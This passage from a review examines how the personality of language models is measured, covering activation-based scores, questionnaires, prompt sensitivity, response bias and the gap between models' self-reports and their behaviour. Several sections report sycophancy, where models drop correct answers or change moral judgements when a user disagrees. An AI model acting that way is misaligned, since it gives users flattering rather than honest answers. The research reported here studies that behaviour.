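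To turn this into a score from 0 to 100, an AI judge rates the replies from the two extreme conditions, but not the neutral replies. If the reserved replies average 10 and the outgoing ones 90, the PVNI score is 10 + 0.44 × (90 − 10) = 45.2.

### Do the methods agree?

Ma and colleagues compared PVNI with two Big Five questionnaires and with an AI judge's ratings of the models' replies. They ran each method with ten sets of reworded or replaced questions and measured how much the scores varied. For Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, the standard deviations were 0.38 to 2.49 points for PVNI, 2.17 to 18.10 for the questionnaires, and 0.54 to 15.31 for the judge's ratings.

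The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers reworded each questionnaire item to keep roughly the same meaning, but gave PVNI and the judge different questions about the same trait. That should make the task harder for PVNI, if anything. But the shorter questionnaire has only ten items per trait, so changing one answer by one step moves a score by 2.5 points out of 100. PVNI averages over many replies, and the judge grades only extreme ones, which are probably easier to grade consistently.

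A stable score can still be wrong, and the average scores suggest that at least some of the methods are inaccurate. Each cell below gives Qwen's score followed by Llama's.

| Trait | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | AI judge | PVNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 82.5 / 72.5 | 87.5 / 86.0 | 82.5 / 96.2 | 83.6 / 94.1 |
| Conscientiousness | 60.0 / 62.5 | 72.9 / 77.7 | 90.5 / 97.7 | 87.6 / 86.6 |
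| Extraversion | 47.5 / 57.5 | 66.7 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 39.3 | 42.9 / 51.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.0 / 77.5 | 88.5 / 85.4 | 93.3 / 95.3 | 93.4 / 95.8 |
| Neuroticism | 45.0 / 42.5 | 38.5 / 30.6 | 28.8 / 12.1 | 36.5 / 32.1 |

The scores need not match, because 80 on a questionnaire may not mean the same as 80 from a judge, but the methods should at least agree on which model scores higher. All four agree on this only for neuroticism. Some of the other differences are tiny, but on openness the shorter questionnaire puts Qwen ten points above Llama and PVNI puts it more than ten points below, a disagreement that better wording is unlikely to fix.

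Ma and colleagues acknowledge several limits of PVNI. The neutral activations may not lie near the line between the two extremes, and directions for different traits can overlap. The method also needs access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't use it on models available only through the developer's service.

The PVNI paper criticises questionnaires for measuring a role the model is playing instead of its own disposition. But PVNI also relies on role-play, because it finds its scale by telling the model to act outgoing and then reserved. It measures how close the model's ordinary state is to each of these performances. This closeness may be a good guide to the model's disposition, but someone would have to check it against behaviour in other situations.

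### How factor analysis finds dimensions

All these methods start with a trait the researcher has already chosen. Researchers can instead use factor analysis to find traits from data. Psychologists used it to arrive at the Big Five, starting from the idea that people have made words for the most important ways they differ. They collected people's ratings on many adjectives and looked for groups of adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together.

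For example, people who get high ratings for "talkative" tend to get high ratings for "energetic" and low ones for "silent". Factor analysis explains this by supposing that all three depend on one hidden dimension, or factor:

rating = loading × position on the factor + everything else.

An adjective's loading measures how strongly it depends on the factor. For example, the loadings might be 0.8 for "talkative", 0.7 for "energetic" and −0.8 for "silent". If nothing else links the adjectives, the correlation between "talkative" and "energetic" should be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the correlation between "talkative" and "silent" should be 0.8 × −0.8 = −0.64. The computer fits the loadings to reproduce all the observed correlations as closely as possible. If "hardworking" and "responsible" correlate with each other but only weakly with "talkative", a second factor is needed.

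The researcher still has to decide how many factors to keep and what to call them. A factor also can't appear if no adjective measures it. The factors describe differences within the group that supplied the data. If everyone in the group were equally honest, honesty would produce no correlations and so no factor, however important it was.

### Do the Big Five apply to AI models?

The Big Five traits summarise how people differ, based on words that people invented to describe each other. Critics object that researchers often apply these traits to language models without first checking that they fit. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) critiques the practice on psychometric grounds and points out that people use the results to compare AI systems and to support claims about how to govern them.

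One problem is that many items assume a human life, as in Lin's example of worrying about the future. The missing answers in Shao and colleagues' data fit this objection. On their Big Five questionnaire, models left about 25% of the extraversion items and 27% of the emotional stability items unanswered. They left below 3.4% unanswered for dominance and moral disengagement, which are more about opinions than about a life.

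Models may also differ in ways that the Big Five traits combine or omit. A model could get a high agreeableness score because it is kind, or because it drops correct answers when a user objects. A developer would want to encourage the first and prevent the second. Models in Pei and colleagues' study also varied a lot in their tendency to accept false premises, which has no obvious place among the five traits.

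Serapio-García and colleagues reply that models learn from human writing, which contains a great deal of information about personality, and produce text that expresses personality too. If readers find one chatbot warmer than another, it's reasonable to describe that difference with the words we use for people. Researchers can then test whether the scales work, and in this study the scales passed most of the tests in the larger tuned models.

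The reply is more convincing about the words than about the five dimensions. The evidence comes from single models that each played many different people, and a model trained on human writing should reproduce the human pattern when it does that. The main differences between AI models could still follow another pattern. Serapio-García seems to accept part of the objection, warning in Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* against "blindly trusting survey instruments" developed for people. Shao and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the questionnaires only as standard prompts that bring out differences between models, and they say the validity of the human traits is still provisional.

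Researchers could also start from scratch and run a factor analysis on models. This requires many models, because correlations across only ten, as in Jeong's study, are too uncertain to show which behaviours go together. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, used this method with 25 models to build a questionnaire from 300 items about 12 possible kinds of AI behaviour, but the scores did not predict what the models did.

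## Do the scores hold still when the prompt changes?

Suppose a model scores 4.0 out of 5 for extraversion. The score is useful only if the model would score about the same on slightly different questions, or halfway through a long conversation. One group of researchers concludes that language models are persistently unstable, and another that they are remarkably stable. They disagree largely because they measured different things.

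### Five kinds of stability

"Stability" can refer to a score staying the same when any of these things happens:

- A tester runs exactly the same prompt again.
- A tester rewords the questions without changing their meaning.
- A tester asks the same questions in a different order.
- A tester changes the context or the language, for example by telling the model that it is in a hospital, or by asking the questions in Chinese.
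- A developer releases a new version of the model.

What a change in score means depends on what caused it. If rewording a question changes the answer, something is wrong with the measurement, because the question still means the same thing. A new context can be a good reason for a new answer, just as people are quieter in libraries than in bars. A new version of a model has different weights, so the old score may no longer apply. In Jeong's pushback test, Gemma2 changed its opinion in every conversation and the newer Gemma3 did so in half of them, though the two models also differ in size.

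Many researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes the same prompt give almost the same answer every time. This hides how close the model was to answering differently. Suppose a model gives a 51% probability to the answer 4 and a 49% probability to 5. At temperature 0 it answers 4 every time, so the test looks perfectly repeatable. If a new wording shifts the probabilities to 49% and 51%, the answer becomes 5 every time. At temperature 1, the model picks each answer in proportion to its probability, so the average would move only from 4.49 to 4.51. Repeatable answers at temperature 0 therefore don't show whether a score will stay the same when the prompt is reworded, and using temperature 0 can make the effect of rewording look much larger than it is.

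Models differ a lot in how repeatable their scores are. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models at their default settings, giving each one the same ADHD symptom questionnaire 50 times, with possible scores from 0 to 36. Without instructions to play a character, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores had a standard deviation of 0.88, and DeepSeek V3.2's had one of 6.28. A single run is therefore a much better guide to Claude's usual score than to DeepSeek's.

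Scores can also change when a test is repeated weeks later, because a company can update a model without telling its users. *Personality testing of large language models*, a 2024 study, looked at how well scores held up over time. According to Scimex's summary, *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?*, Llama 3 and GPT-4o were fairly consistent, while GPT-4 and Gemini varied more. All of these models are now old, and we can't infer from this result how consistent their successors are.

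### How much of a score belongs to the model?

We can put several kinds of instability into one number by asking how much of the variation in scores is due to differences between models. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and

share between models = model variance ÷ (model variance + prompt variance + residual variance).

The prompt variance comes from wordings that raise or lower scores across models. The residual variance is everything left over, including randomness between runs and wordings that affect some models more than others.

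Suppose that the standard deviation of firmness scores is 10 points across models, 5 points across wordings, and 5 points for the residual. The models' share of the variance is then 100/(100 + 25 + 25), or about 0.67. This is also the correlation we should expect between two tests of the same models if each test of each model uses a different wording. If we turned the scores into letters at the median, the same-letter formula from earlier gives a model about a 73% chance of getting the same letter on both tests. With four independent scales like this one, the chance of getting the same four letters both times is about 29%.

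If we test each model once with each of five wordings and average the scores, the prompt and residual variances both fall to a fifth, and the share rises to 100/(100 + 5 + 5), or 0.91. A researcher who finds that wording matters can therefore often fix the problem by averaging over more wordings.

Some of the variance may not need fixing. If a wording makes every model look three points firmer, it won't change which model is the firmest, as long as they all get that wording. The shift still matters when someone compares scores from two studies, or compares a score with a fixed cut-off like Jeong's. A wording that makes Gemma look firmer and Qwen look softer is a problem for all of these comparisons.

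A high share isn't enough by itself, though, since a response bias can be very stable too.

### Two million answers

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI conference, 2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected more than 2 million questionnaire answers to measure how much models' scores change. Using a test framework they called PERSIST, they tested models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model took a 44-question Big Five test and a 27-question test of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, answering on a scale from 1 to 5.

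The researchers put the questions in 250 random orders. They also had a language model write 100 rewordings of each question, and two of the researchers checked and improved the rewordings. They ran everything at temperature 0 except when they studied reasoning.

Their best-known result is that even models with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3 on individual questions. A model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1), or exactly 0.3. That is noticeable for a model at temperature 0, but it's hardly a change of personality. The result also rests on few models, since only Llama 3.1 405B and two DeepSeek models were known to be that large.

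Larger models were generally more consistent than smaller ones. Their scores were also more flattering and closer to the ends of the scale. Tosato and colleagues point out that this could explain some of the larger models' consistency, because a model that already answers 5 can only move down.

The standard deviation of 0.3 is for one question, but a trait score is an average over several questions, so it should vary less. If *s* is the standard deviation for each of *k* questions, and *c* is the average correlation between their changes, then

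standard deviation of the trait score = s × √((1 + (k − 1) × c)/k).

A 44-question Big Five test has about nine questions for each trait. If the answers change independently of each other, *c* is 0 and the standard deviation falls from 0.3 for a single question to 0.10 for the trait score. If *c* is 0.2, it falls to about 0.16, and if all nine answers always rise and fall together, it stays at 0.3. If models' true scores on the trait also have a standard deviation of 0.3, the share of variance that comes from differences between models is 0.90, 0.78 and 0.50 in these three cases. So a standard deviation of 0.3 on single questions is compatible with both a good test and a very poor one.

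### Why does the order of the questions matter?

If a model sees each question in a new conversation, it has no record of the others, so their order can't affect its answers. Tosato and colleagues confirm that reordering adds variability only when the earlier questions and answers stay in the conversation. Their models normally answered the questions one at a time and could see those earlier exchanges.

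Gates Cambridge reports that earlier researchers had skewed their results by giving models a whole questionnaire at once, so that each answer built on the one before. Serapio-García and colleagues avoided this simply by showing the model each item separately. But real conversations have a history, so a score from isolated questions may not describe how a model answers after an hour of talking to someone.

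Tosato and colleagues tested the effect of conversation history directly by asking models reworded questions with and without their earlier answers visible. Seeing those answers made models with fewer than 50 billion parameters much more variable, while the four larger models became more consistent. The data don't show why, but large models may use their earlier answers as a guide to the character they are playing, while small ones may be easily swayed by any preceding text.

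Rewording made the scores vary more than reordering did in the four large models, but made no clear difference in the 19 smaller ones. The paper reports a p-value below 0.01 for the large models. The usual test for paired differences can't produce a value that small from four cases, so the test probably counted each question, rather than each model, as a case. If so, the result is good evidence about those four models but weak evidence about large models in general.

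### Does reasoning make the answers steadier?

Tosato and colleagues found that models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude families were less consistent when reasoning was turned on, and that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models became less consistent as they reasoned more. Yet with more reasoning, the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models generally gave a higher probability to the answers they chose. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification each time and then answers confidently in line with it.

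This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of question order from that of random sampling. The researchers ran it at a temperature of 0.6 because reasoning models do badly at 0. A model that answers directly makes only one or a few random choices, while a model that reasons first may make hundreds. Some of the extra variability would therefore appear even if the question order never changed. The researchers could separate the two effects by repeating each order several times.

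They also checked whether the scores vary because the questions ask a model about human experiences. They replaced "Is depressed, blue", for example, with "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers were about as variable as before, though questions adapted to models may still be more valid.

Tosato and colleagues' data don't support their broad conclusion that current models may lack the architecture needed for consistent behaviour, and that this makes them risky in areas such as healthcare. Changing a self-rating from 4 to 5 is very different from changing a medical recommendation, and they acknowledge that self-reports may not reflect how instability affects a model's behaviour.

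### A divorce, a bar and another language

The PERSIST experiments were meant to keep the meaning of each question the same. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) changed the situation instead. They told models that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had gone through one of six life events, such as a divorce or losing a job. The models took a Big Five test before and after, with each trait scored out of 60.

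Without any such context, scores hardly varied over five repetitions. But when GPT-4o-mini answered as if it had just been through a divorce, its extraversion fell by 10.3 points, its agreeableness fell by 5.6, and its neuroticism rose by 11.6. The effects of places were mostly smaller. (The results for Claude Sonnet 4 are hard to interpret. The text describes a rise in neuroticism of more than 14 points after a divorce, but a table gives Claude the smallest average change of any model for that event. Rises and falls may have cancelled out in the average.)

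Yu and colleagues say that models overreact to life events compared with people, often by a factor of ten or more. This comparison isn't very fair, because their prompts explicitly told the model to take the situation into account, while psychologists who follow people through a divorce don't normally tell them to answer with the divorce in mind. A model that follows the instruction should report more distress. The experiment shows that a questionnaire score describes the character the model is playing, but it doesn't show that the model is unreliable.

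Yu and colleagues found a more worrying result when they ran AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building AI agents, with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model. AutoGen's conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several of the places, while GPT-4o-mini on its own usually lost about 2. The weights were the same, so the difference must come from the system around them. Someone who looks up GPT-4o-mini's profile before building an agent with it could be badly misled.

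Changing the language can also change the scores. In a study published in *Royal Society Open Science* in 2026, researchers at a Chinese university gave a 60-question Big Five test to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Baidu's Ernie 3.5 and Mistral's Le Chat. They tested every model 30 times in English and 30 times in Chinese, and also tested Le Chat in French, according to *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, a report on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus. Several models gave measurably different answers in different languages. *AIPsychoBench* compared seven other languages with English and found differences of 5% to 20.2% in 43 of 112 psychological categories.

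One possible reason is that a translated question doesn't mean quite the same as the original. Another is that people who write in Chinese and people who write in English describe themselves differently, and a model that learned from both picked up the difference. In that case, the model really is playing a somewhat different character in each language, and a single profile would leave that out. The effect may also extend beyond questionnaires. *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (Tran, 2026) describes a study in which Claude used more polite phrasing and showed more warmth in Arabic.

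People choosing between models most need to know whether a new language shifts all the models' scores by a similar amount. If every model scores lower on extraversion in Chinese, we can compare each one with the Chinese average. If some rise and others fall, we need a separate profile of each model for each language.

### Why did another study find that wording hardly matters?

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion than Tosato and colleagues. They told seven models, including GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, to act as a person with strong, moderate or weak signs of ADHD. Each instruction came in three versions: a description in words, a list of ratings, and a reworded description. The models wrote stories about a typical working day and filled in the ADHD questionnaire. Three AI judges that weren't given the instructions rated the same symptoms from the stories.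 On a sample of 20 stories, their ratings closely matched those of five psychologists.

The researchers then divided up the variance across 3,473 conversations.

| Source of variance | Questionnaire | Judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned character | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Model | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Version of the instructions | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Residual | 6.8% | 7.2% |

The version of the instructions explains less than 1% of the variance, but this doesn't mean the version makes no difference. The total variance is very large because the average questionnaire score was 1.2 for the weak character and 29.0 for the strong one, so almost any other effect would be a small percentage of it.

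To measure how well the questionnaire distinguishes the models, we should leave out the characters, because the researchers assigned them. The share between models is then 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5 + 6.8), or about 0.04. For the judges' ratings it is 2.6/(2.6 + 0.6 + 7.2), or 0.25. So we can learn very little from a single conversation about which model it is, at least when the model is playing an assigned character. The study was about whether models can keep up a character in simulations of human behaviour, and for that purpose it's good if all the models respond alike.

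The 0.5% figure also understates the effect of wording. For the moderate character, the average score was 15.1 with the list of ratings, 19.3 with the reworded description and 21.1 with the original one. From these averages and the overall spread, we estimate that the version of the instructions accounts for about 40% of the variance within the moderate character. For the strong character, the list of ratings gave the highest scores instead of the lowest. These opposite effects partly cancel out in the overall analysis, and the rest ends up in the residual.

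The two studies reach different conclusions, but they found similar amounts of variation relative to the range of their scales. The averages and standard deviations that Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues report imply a total standard deviation of about 11 points. A residual of 6.8% of the variance is therefore a standard deviation of about 3 points, or 8% of the 36-point range. Tosato and colleagues' 0.3 is 7.5% of the four-point range from 1 to 5. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is for a 12-question total and the second is for single questions, and the studies varied different parts of the prompt. Neither study shows that models have no consistent tendencies, or that the wording can safely be ignored.

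Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also followed conversations for 18 turns. The models' questionnaire scores barely changed, but the judges saw less and less of the assigned character. Their average rating for the strong character fell from 17.5 after six turns to 14.0 after 18. GPT 5.1's rating fell by 5.5 points and Claude's by 1.6. The models may have been drifting back towards their usual behaviour, or the conversation may have moved on to topics where ADHD was less visible. Either way, a tester who relied only on the questionnaire would have missed the change.

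### Are types steadier than traits?

The fairest way to compare types and traits would be to retest the same models many times, score the same answers both ways, and see which result changes less. Nobody seems to have done this. La Cava and Tagarelli came closest. They gave 12 open models both a 60-question type test and a 44-question Big Five test, and repeated each test many times at temperatures of 0.01 and 0.7, asking the questions separately and in random order.

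Falcon, a model with 7 billion parameters, got two different types at the low temperature and 12 at the higher one. Its average Big Five scores changed much less. The largest changes La Cava and Tagarelli mention are drops of about 10% in agreeableness and openness. Vicuna and SOLAR also spread out over more types, though not as much as Falcon.

Llama 3 8B, by contrast, stayed an ENFJ at both temperatures, even though its neuroticism score rose by 27%. The four letters don't include neuroticism, so the rise didn't affect the type. The other Llama models, Gemma and Phi3 also remained ENFJs. A type can stay the same if all the scores behind it are far from the cut-offs, or if the trait that changes isn't part of the type.

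These results fit the mathematics of cut-offs, but they don't show which method is better. La Cava and Tagarelli report how often each type came up, but for the Big Five they report averages over all the repetitions. An average can stay the same while the individual results become much more scattered. If Falcon's answers had become random, for instance, its types would have varied widely, while its average scores would have been near the middle of the scale. The two tests also used different questions. A fair comparison would need the spread of the Big Five scores across repetitions.

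In *Large Language Models Demonstrate Distinct Personality Profiles*, Heston and Gillette (2025) also gave both kinds of test to the same models, four chatbots from April 2024. They found distinct profiles, but this doesn't show whether types or scores are more stable.

There is very little retest evidence for the type codes of AI models. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* (Tshimula, Galekwa and Chikhaoui, 2026) reviews 26 studies. Some used models to guess people's personalities, and others tested the models themselves. The review describes models' profiles as reproducible but dependent on context, and questions whether a system whose output varies with prompts and versions has stable dispositions at all. Researchers who publish a type for a model rarely say how often the model keeps all four letters when they reword the questions, though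 this is what users of the type would most want to know.

The MTI has the same gap. Jeong reports neither a retest nor a second set of equivalent prompts, so we don't know whether Mistral would still be "Guided" if the user disagreed in other words or about other topics. Jeong plans to study the effects of new system prompts and new model versions.

### Is sensitivity to prompts an error or a trait?

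Most researchers treat sensitivity to prompts as a defect. Tosato and colleagues cite a study in which a model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points across prompts with the same meaning. Jeong instead treats the amount by which a model's answers change as a trait, called Reactivity in the MTI, and doesn't consider a "Fluid" model worse than an "Anchored" one.

This could make sense, because some people's moods change more than others', and psychologists can measure that as a stable difference. In the same way, one model might reliably change its answers more than another. If rewording a question changes a model's Compliance score, that change could then be both an error in Compliance and evidence about Reactivity. A high Reactivity score should also make us less sure of the model's other scores, so the MTI could use it to set the error margins on those scores.

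But Reactivity is a trait only if it is itself stable. We would have to write two separate sets of rewordings, measure each model's sensitivity with both, and check whether the same models come out as sensitive each time. If the correlation between the two sets is *r*, the standard formula for the reliability of both sets together is

reliability = 2r/(1 + r).

A correlation of 0.5 would give a reliability of 0.67, which is a reasonable start. A correlation near zero would mean that each model is sensitive to particular phrases and that "Fluid" reflects the choice of prompts more than the model.

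This test needs many prompts, because the difference between two answers is a noisy measure of how much a model's answers vary. If some feature of the answers follows a bell curve, the size of the difference between two random answers has a standard deviation of about 76% of its average. We would need nearly 60 independent pairs to reduce the standard error to 10% of that average. Jeong used about 193 runs per model for all four scales together.

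There are some signs that sensitivity is more than one thing. Among the nine post-trained models, Jeong found a correlation of 0.57 between changes in length and changes in important words, and kept them as separate components. Jeong also writes that Mistral was extremely sensitive to its circumstances in earlier experiments, and that this helped inspire the idea of treating sensitivity as temperament. Yet Mistral's published Reactivity score is the fifth highest of the ten, below that of EXAONE, which Jeong had noted for its independence. The earlier experiments may have measured another kind of sensitivity, but a general trait should show up in both those experiments and the Reactivity score.

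Tosato and colleagues found that conversation history made small models more variable and large ones less so, so the difference in sensitivity between a small and a large model depends on whether the test includes history. They also found that larger models were more consistent overall. Jeong dropped coherence from the MTI because larger models have more of it, and the same argument could apply to Reactivity. Jeong found no clear link between Reactivity and size, but the ten models tested had at most 9 billion parameters, a far narrower range of sizes than in PERSIST.

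The reactivity score also combines changes that a user would want with changes that a user wouldn't. Good advice may well differ between a hospital and a boardroom, but it shouldn't depend on how someone words the question. A model could get a middling score by adapting sensibly to new situations or by giving erratic answers to the same question.

*Model Medicine*, the earlier paper in Jeong's series, proposes to fix this by splitting Reactivity into one measure of whether a model keeps its answer when it should and another of its flexibility. This seems like a clear improvement, although someone would have to decide in advance which changes are appropriate. That decision is easy for simple rewordings, and Tosato and colleagues may already have the data to start with. They have 100 rewordings of every question, so they could split the rewordings into two sets of 50 and check whether the same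 models are the most sensitive in both.

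## Do the scores describe how a model behaves?

A score that stays stable when the test is repeated or reworded may still have little to do with the trait it is named after. A model might respond to the format of the questions instead of their content, or respond to the content but describe itself inaccurately. Both problems affect continuous scores as much as types.

### A model that answers 4 to everything

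Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treat each answer on a questionnaire as the sum of three parts. On a scale from 1 to 5, the answer to an ordinary or "forward" item such as "I am talkative" is

answer = trait + response bias + noise,

and the answer to a reverse-keyed item such as "I am often silent" is

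answer = (6 − trait) + response bias + noise.

A stronger trait raises answers to forward items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones, whereas a response bias moves both in the same direction.

Suppose a model has a neutral trait of 3 and a bias of +1. Ignoring noise, it answers 3 + 1 = 4 to "I am talkative" and (6 − 3) + 1 = 4 to the reverse-keyed item "I am often silent". Before averaging, the researcher subtracts the answers to reverse-keyed items from 6, which turns those 4s into 2s. The model therefore scores 4 on a test with only forward items, 2 on a test with only reverse-keyed items, and 3 on a test with equal numbers of each.

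A type test with a cut-off at 3 would label this model an extravert if all the items were forward-keyed and an introvert if all were reverse-keyed, even though the model gave the same answer every time. On the balanced test, its score would be exactly at the cut-off, so its letter (E or I) would depend on noise or on the rule for ties.

For any other mixture of items,

score = trait + (1 − 2 × share of reverse-keyed items) × bias.

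If 20% of the items are reverse-keyed, our model scores 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.6. A researcher could therefore make it look more or less extraverted just by choosing different items.

### How much of the difference between models is bias?

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models the IPIP-NEO, the 300-item Big Five questionnaire that Serapio-García and colleagues also used, and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. For each trait, they averaged a model's answers to the forward items and, separately, to the reverse-keyed items, before reversing any scores. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high averages on the forward items should have low averages on the reverse-keyed items. If they differ mainly in response bias, the two averages should be positively correlated.

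For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models. In this framework,

share of variation due to bias = (1 + correlation)/2,

which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Over all five traits, the share was 9% to 16% in people and 81% to 90% in models. Five of the models gave the same answer to all 300 items, but the result doesn't depend on them. Without those five, the correlations were 0.55 to 0.74, which still implies a share of about 78% to 87%.

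Suppose we score neuroticism once from the forward items and once from the reverse-keyed items, and assign type letters by splitting each set of scores at its median. After the usual reversal, the two scores correlate at 0.82 in people and −0.68 in models. If the scores follow a bell curve, the same-letter formula from earlier gives about 81% of people the same letter both times, but only about 26% of models.

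Real questionnaires usually mix forward and reverse-keyed items, and a good balance removes most of the bias. The IPIP-NEO has 33 forward and 27 reverse-keyed items for neuroticism, so a bias of +1 on each answer changes the final score by only 0.1. The figure of 81% to 90% therefore describes variation in the models' answers, not in their final scores on this questionnaire. The paper's title overstates the problem for well-balanced tests, but it is a fair warning about the many tests with few or no reverse-keyed items.

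The share is also high partly because the models hardly differ in the traits, so even a small bias can account for most of the variation. On agreeableness and conscientiousness, the ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were typically no more biased than the median person.

More capable models were somewhat less biased. Among the 46 open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones were slightly less biased, but not significantly so for any trait. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones on average, though still more biased than people overall. Meyer and colleagues don't know what causes the bias. Some models leaned towards the low end of the scale, whereas a general habit of agreeing would push every model towards the high end.

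### Why biased tests look reliable

Response bias can make a test look very reliable. If one model tends to pick high numbers and another tends to pick low ones, the first will give higher answers to all the forward items. Across the two models, the items will then agree closely, as they would if they all measured one trait.

To see how common this is, Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk-taking to the five Big Five scales. On tests with almost no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61, and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced tests, the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52. Across all 29 measures, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 in people. For these models, then, the share of reverse-keyed items alone predicts almost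 perfectly how reliable a test will look.

The pattern was much the same when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, let the models see earlier questions, or read the answers from the models' probabilities. Reverse-keyed items often contain words such as "not", which models can misread, but leaving out items with negations made little difference to the Big Five results.

Serapio-García and colleagues found high reliability on the nearly balanced IPIP-NEO, but they had one model play many characters, which creates differences in the traits. Meyer and colleagues compared models in their default state, which is usually what someone choosing a model wants to know. Each model's bias was also fairly stable within the same kind of test, so a retest may not expose it.

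### Do questions about AI behaviour work better?

Balancing a questionnaire removes response bias, but the remaining score might still not predict behaviour, possibly because the questions are about human life. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using items about what AI models do, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". This newer version of the paper introduced earlier compares the models' answers with ratings by people as well as by AI judges.

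Each of the 25 models answered all 300 items 30 times. Factor analysis of the 240 agree-or-disagree items produced five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness (caution and refusals), boldness and verbosity. Contreras kept the 100 items that fitted them best. The questionnaire did extremely well on the usual internal checks. The factors came out almost the same in both halves of the data, and alpha was at least 0.93 for each.

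Contreras then gave each of the 25 models 20 ordinary requests, such as one for restaurant recommendations, five times each, which produced 2,500 replies. Three AI judges rated the replies on the five factors, but no judge rated replies from its own developer's models. In addition, 151 people rated 300 of the replies. The table shows the correlations across models.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
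|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and AI judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves correlated only weakly, if at all, with either group's ratings. The average correlation between self-descriptions and people's ratings had a 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.18.

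Noise in the ratings can't explain most of this. The reliability of people's ratings was 0.31 to 0.62, so perfect self-reports would have correlated with them at about 0.55 to 0.78, far above 0.09.

Guardedness is the most convincing failure, because it is the trait that people rated most reliably and on which they agreed most closely with the AI judges. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly above average.

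The result for deference is much less informative. All 25 models rejected a deferential description of themselves, scoring between 1.01 and 1.98 out of 5, so the questionnaire found little difference between them. The ratings of deference were also among the least reliable, and people and AI judges hardly agreed.

Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 would be about 0.71 after correcting for unreliable measurement, but the interval around the 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity was almost unrelated to how many words a model wrote (0.12) and slightly more closely related to how often it offered further help (0.35), so the questionnaire may measure unrequested extras rather than length. With five factors and only 25 models, a single correlation of 0.40 could also be due to chance.

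The results for responsiveness show a risk in using AI judges. The questionnaire scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings, so someone who checked only against the AI judges might have concluded that the questionnaire worked. The difference between the two correlations was barely significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras did not correct for multiple comparisons.

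Contreras also included 60 items that describe a situation and ask which of four responses the model would give. The models' rankings on these items were unrelated to their rankings on the agree-or-disagree items about the same subjects, with an average correlation of −0.07. So the models' self-reports are inconsistent even with each other when the question format changes.

### Do human traits predict what models do?

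Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared questionnaires with tasks from psychology experiments. They gave 12 models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals. The models then did four kinds of task:

- In a card game, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some win points and others lose them. Turning over more cards counts as taking more risk.
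- The model pairs names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad", which tests for stereotypes.
- The model answers factual questions and states its confidence, then states it again on review. The researchers score whether its confidence matches its accuracy and whether the two statements agree.
- The model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's contrary opinion. Changing its answer counts as sycophancy.

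The researchers used studies of people to predict how each trait should relate to each task. For example, agreeable people tend to conform more. Only about 24% of the relationships they tested in the models were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the expected direction, compared with 50% for guessing. The largest Qwen model did much better, at 82% of its relationships, but one good result among 12 models could be chance.

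Han and colleagues also instructed the models to be agreeable. Their self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but their sycophancy changed little and inconsistently. An instruction that clearly changes a questionnaire score may therefore hardly affect the behaviour the score is supposed to predict.

This is good evidence against assuming that human results carry over to models, but it is a harsh test of self-report. Broad traits predict specific actions poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed about 0.20. A study would need about 194 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. Han and colleagues instead varied each model's system prompt, temperature and random seed, which may produce little real variation in personality.

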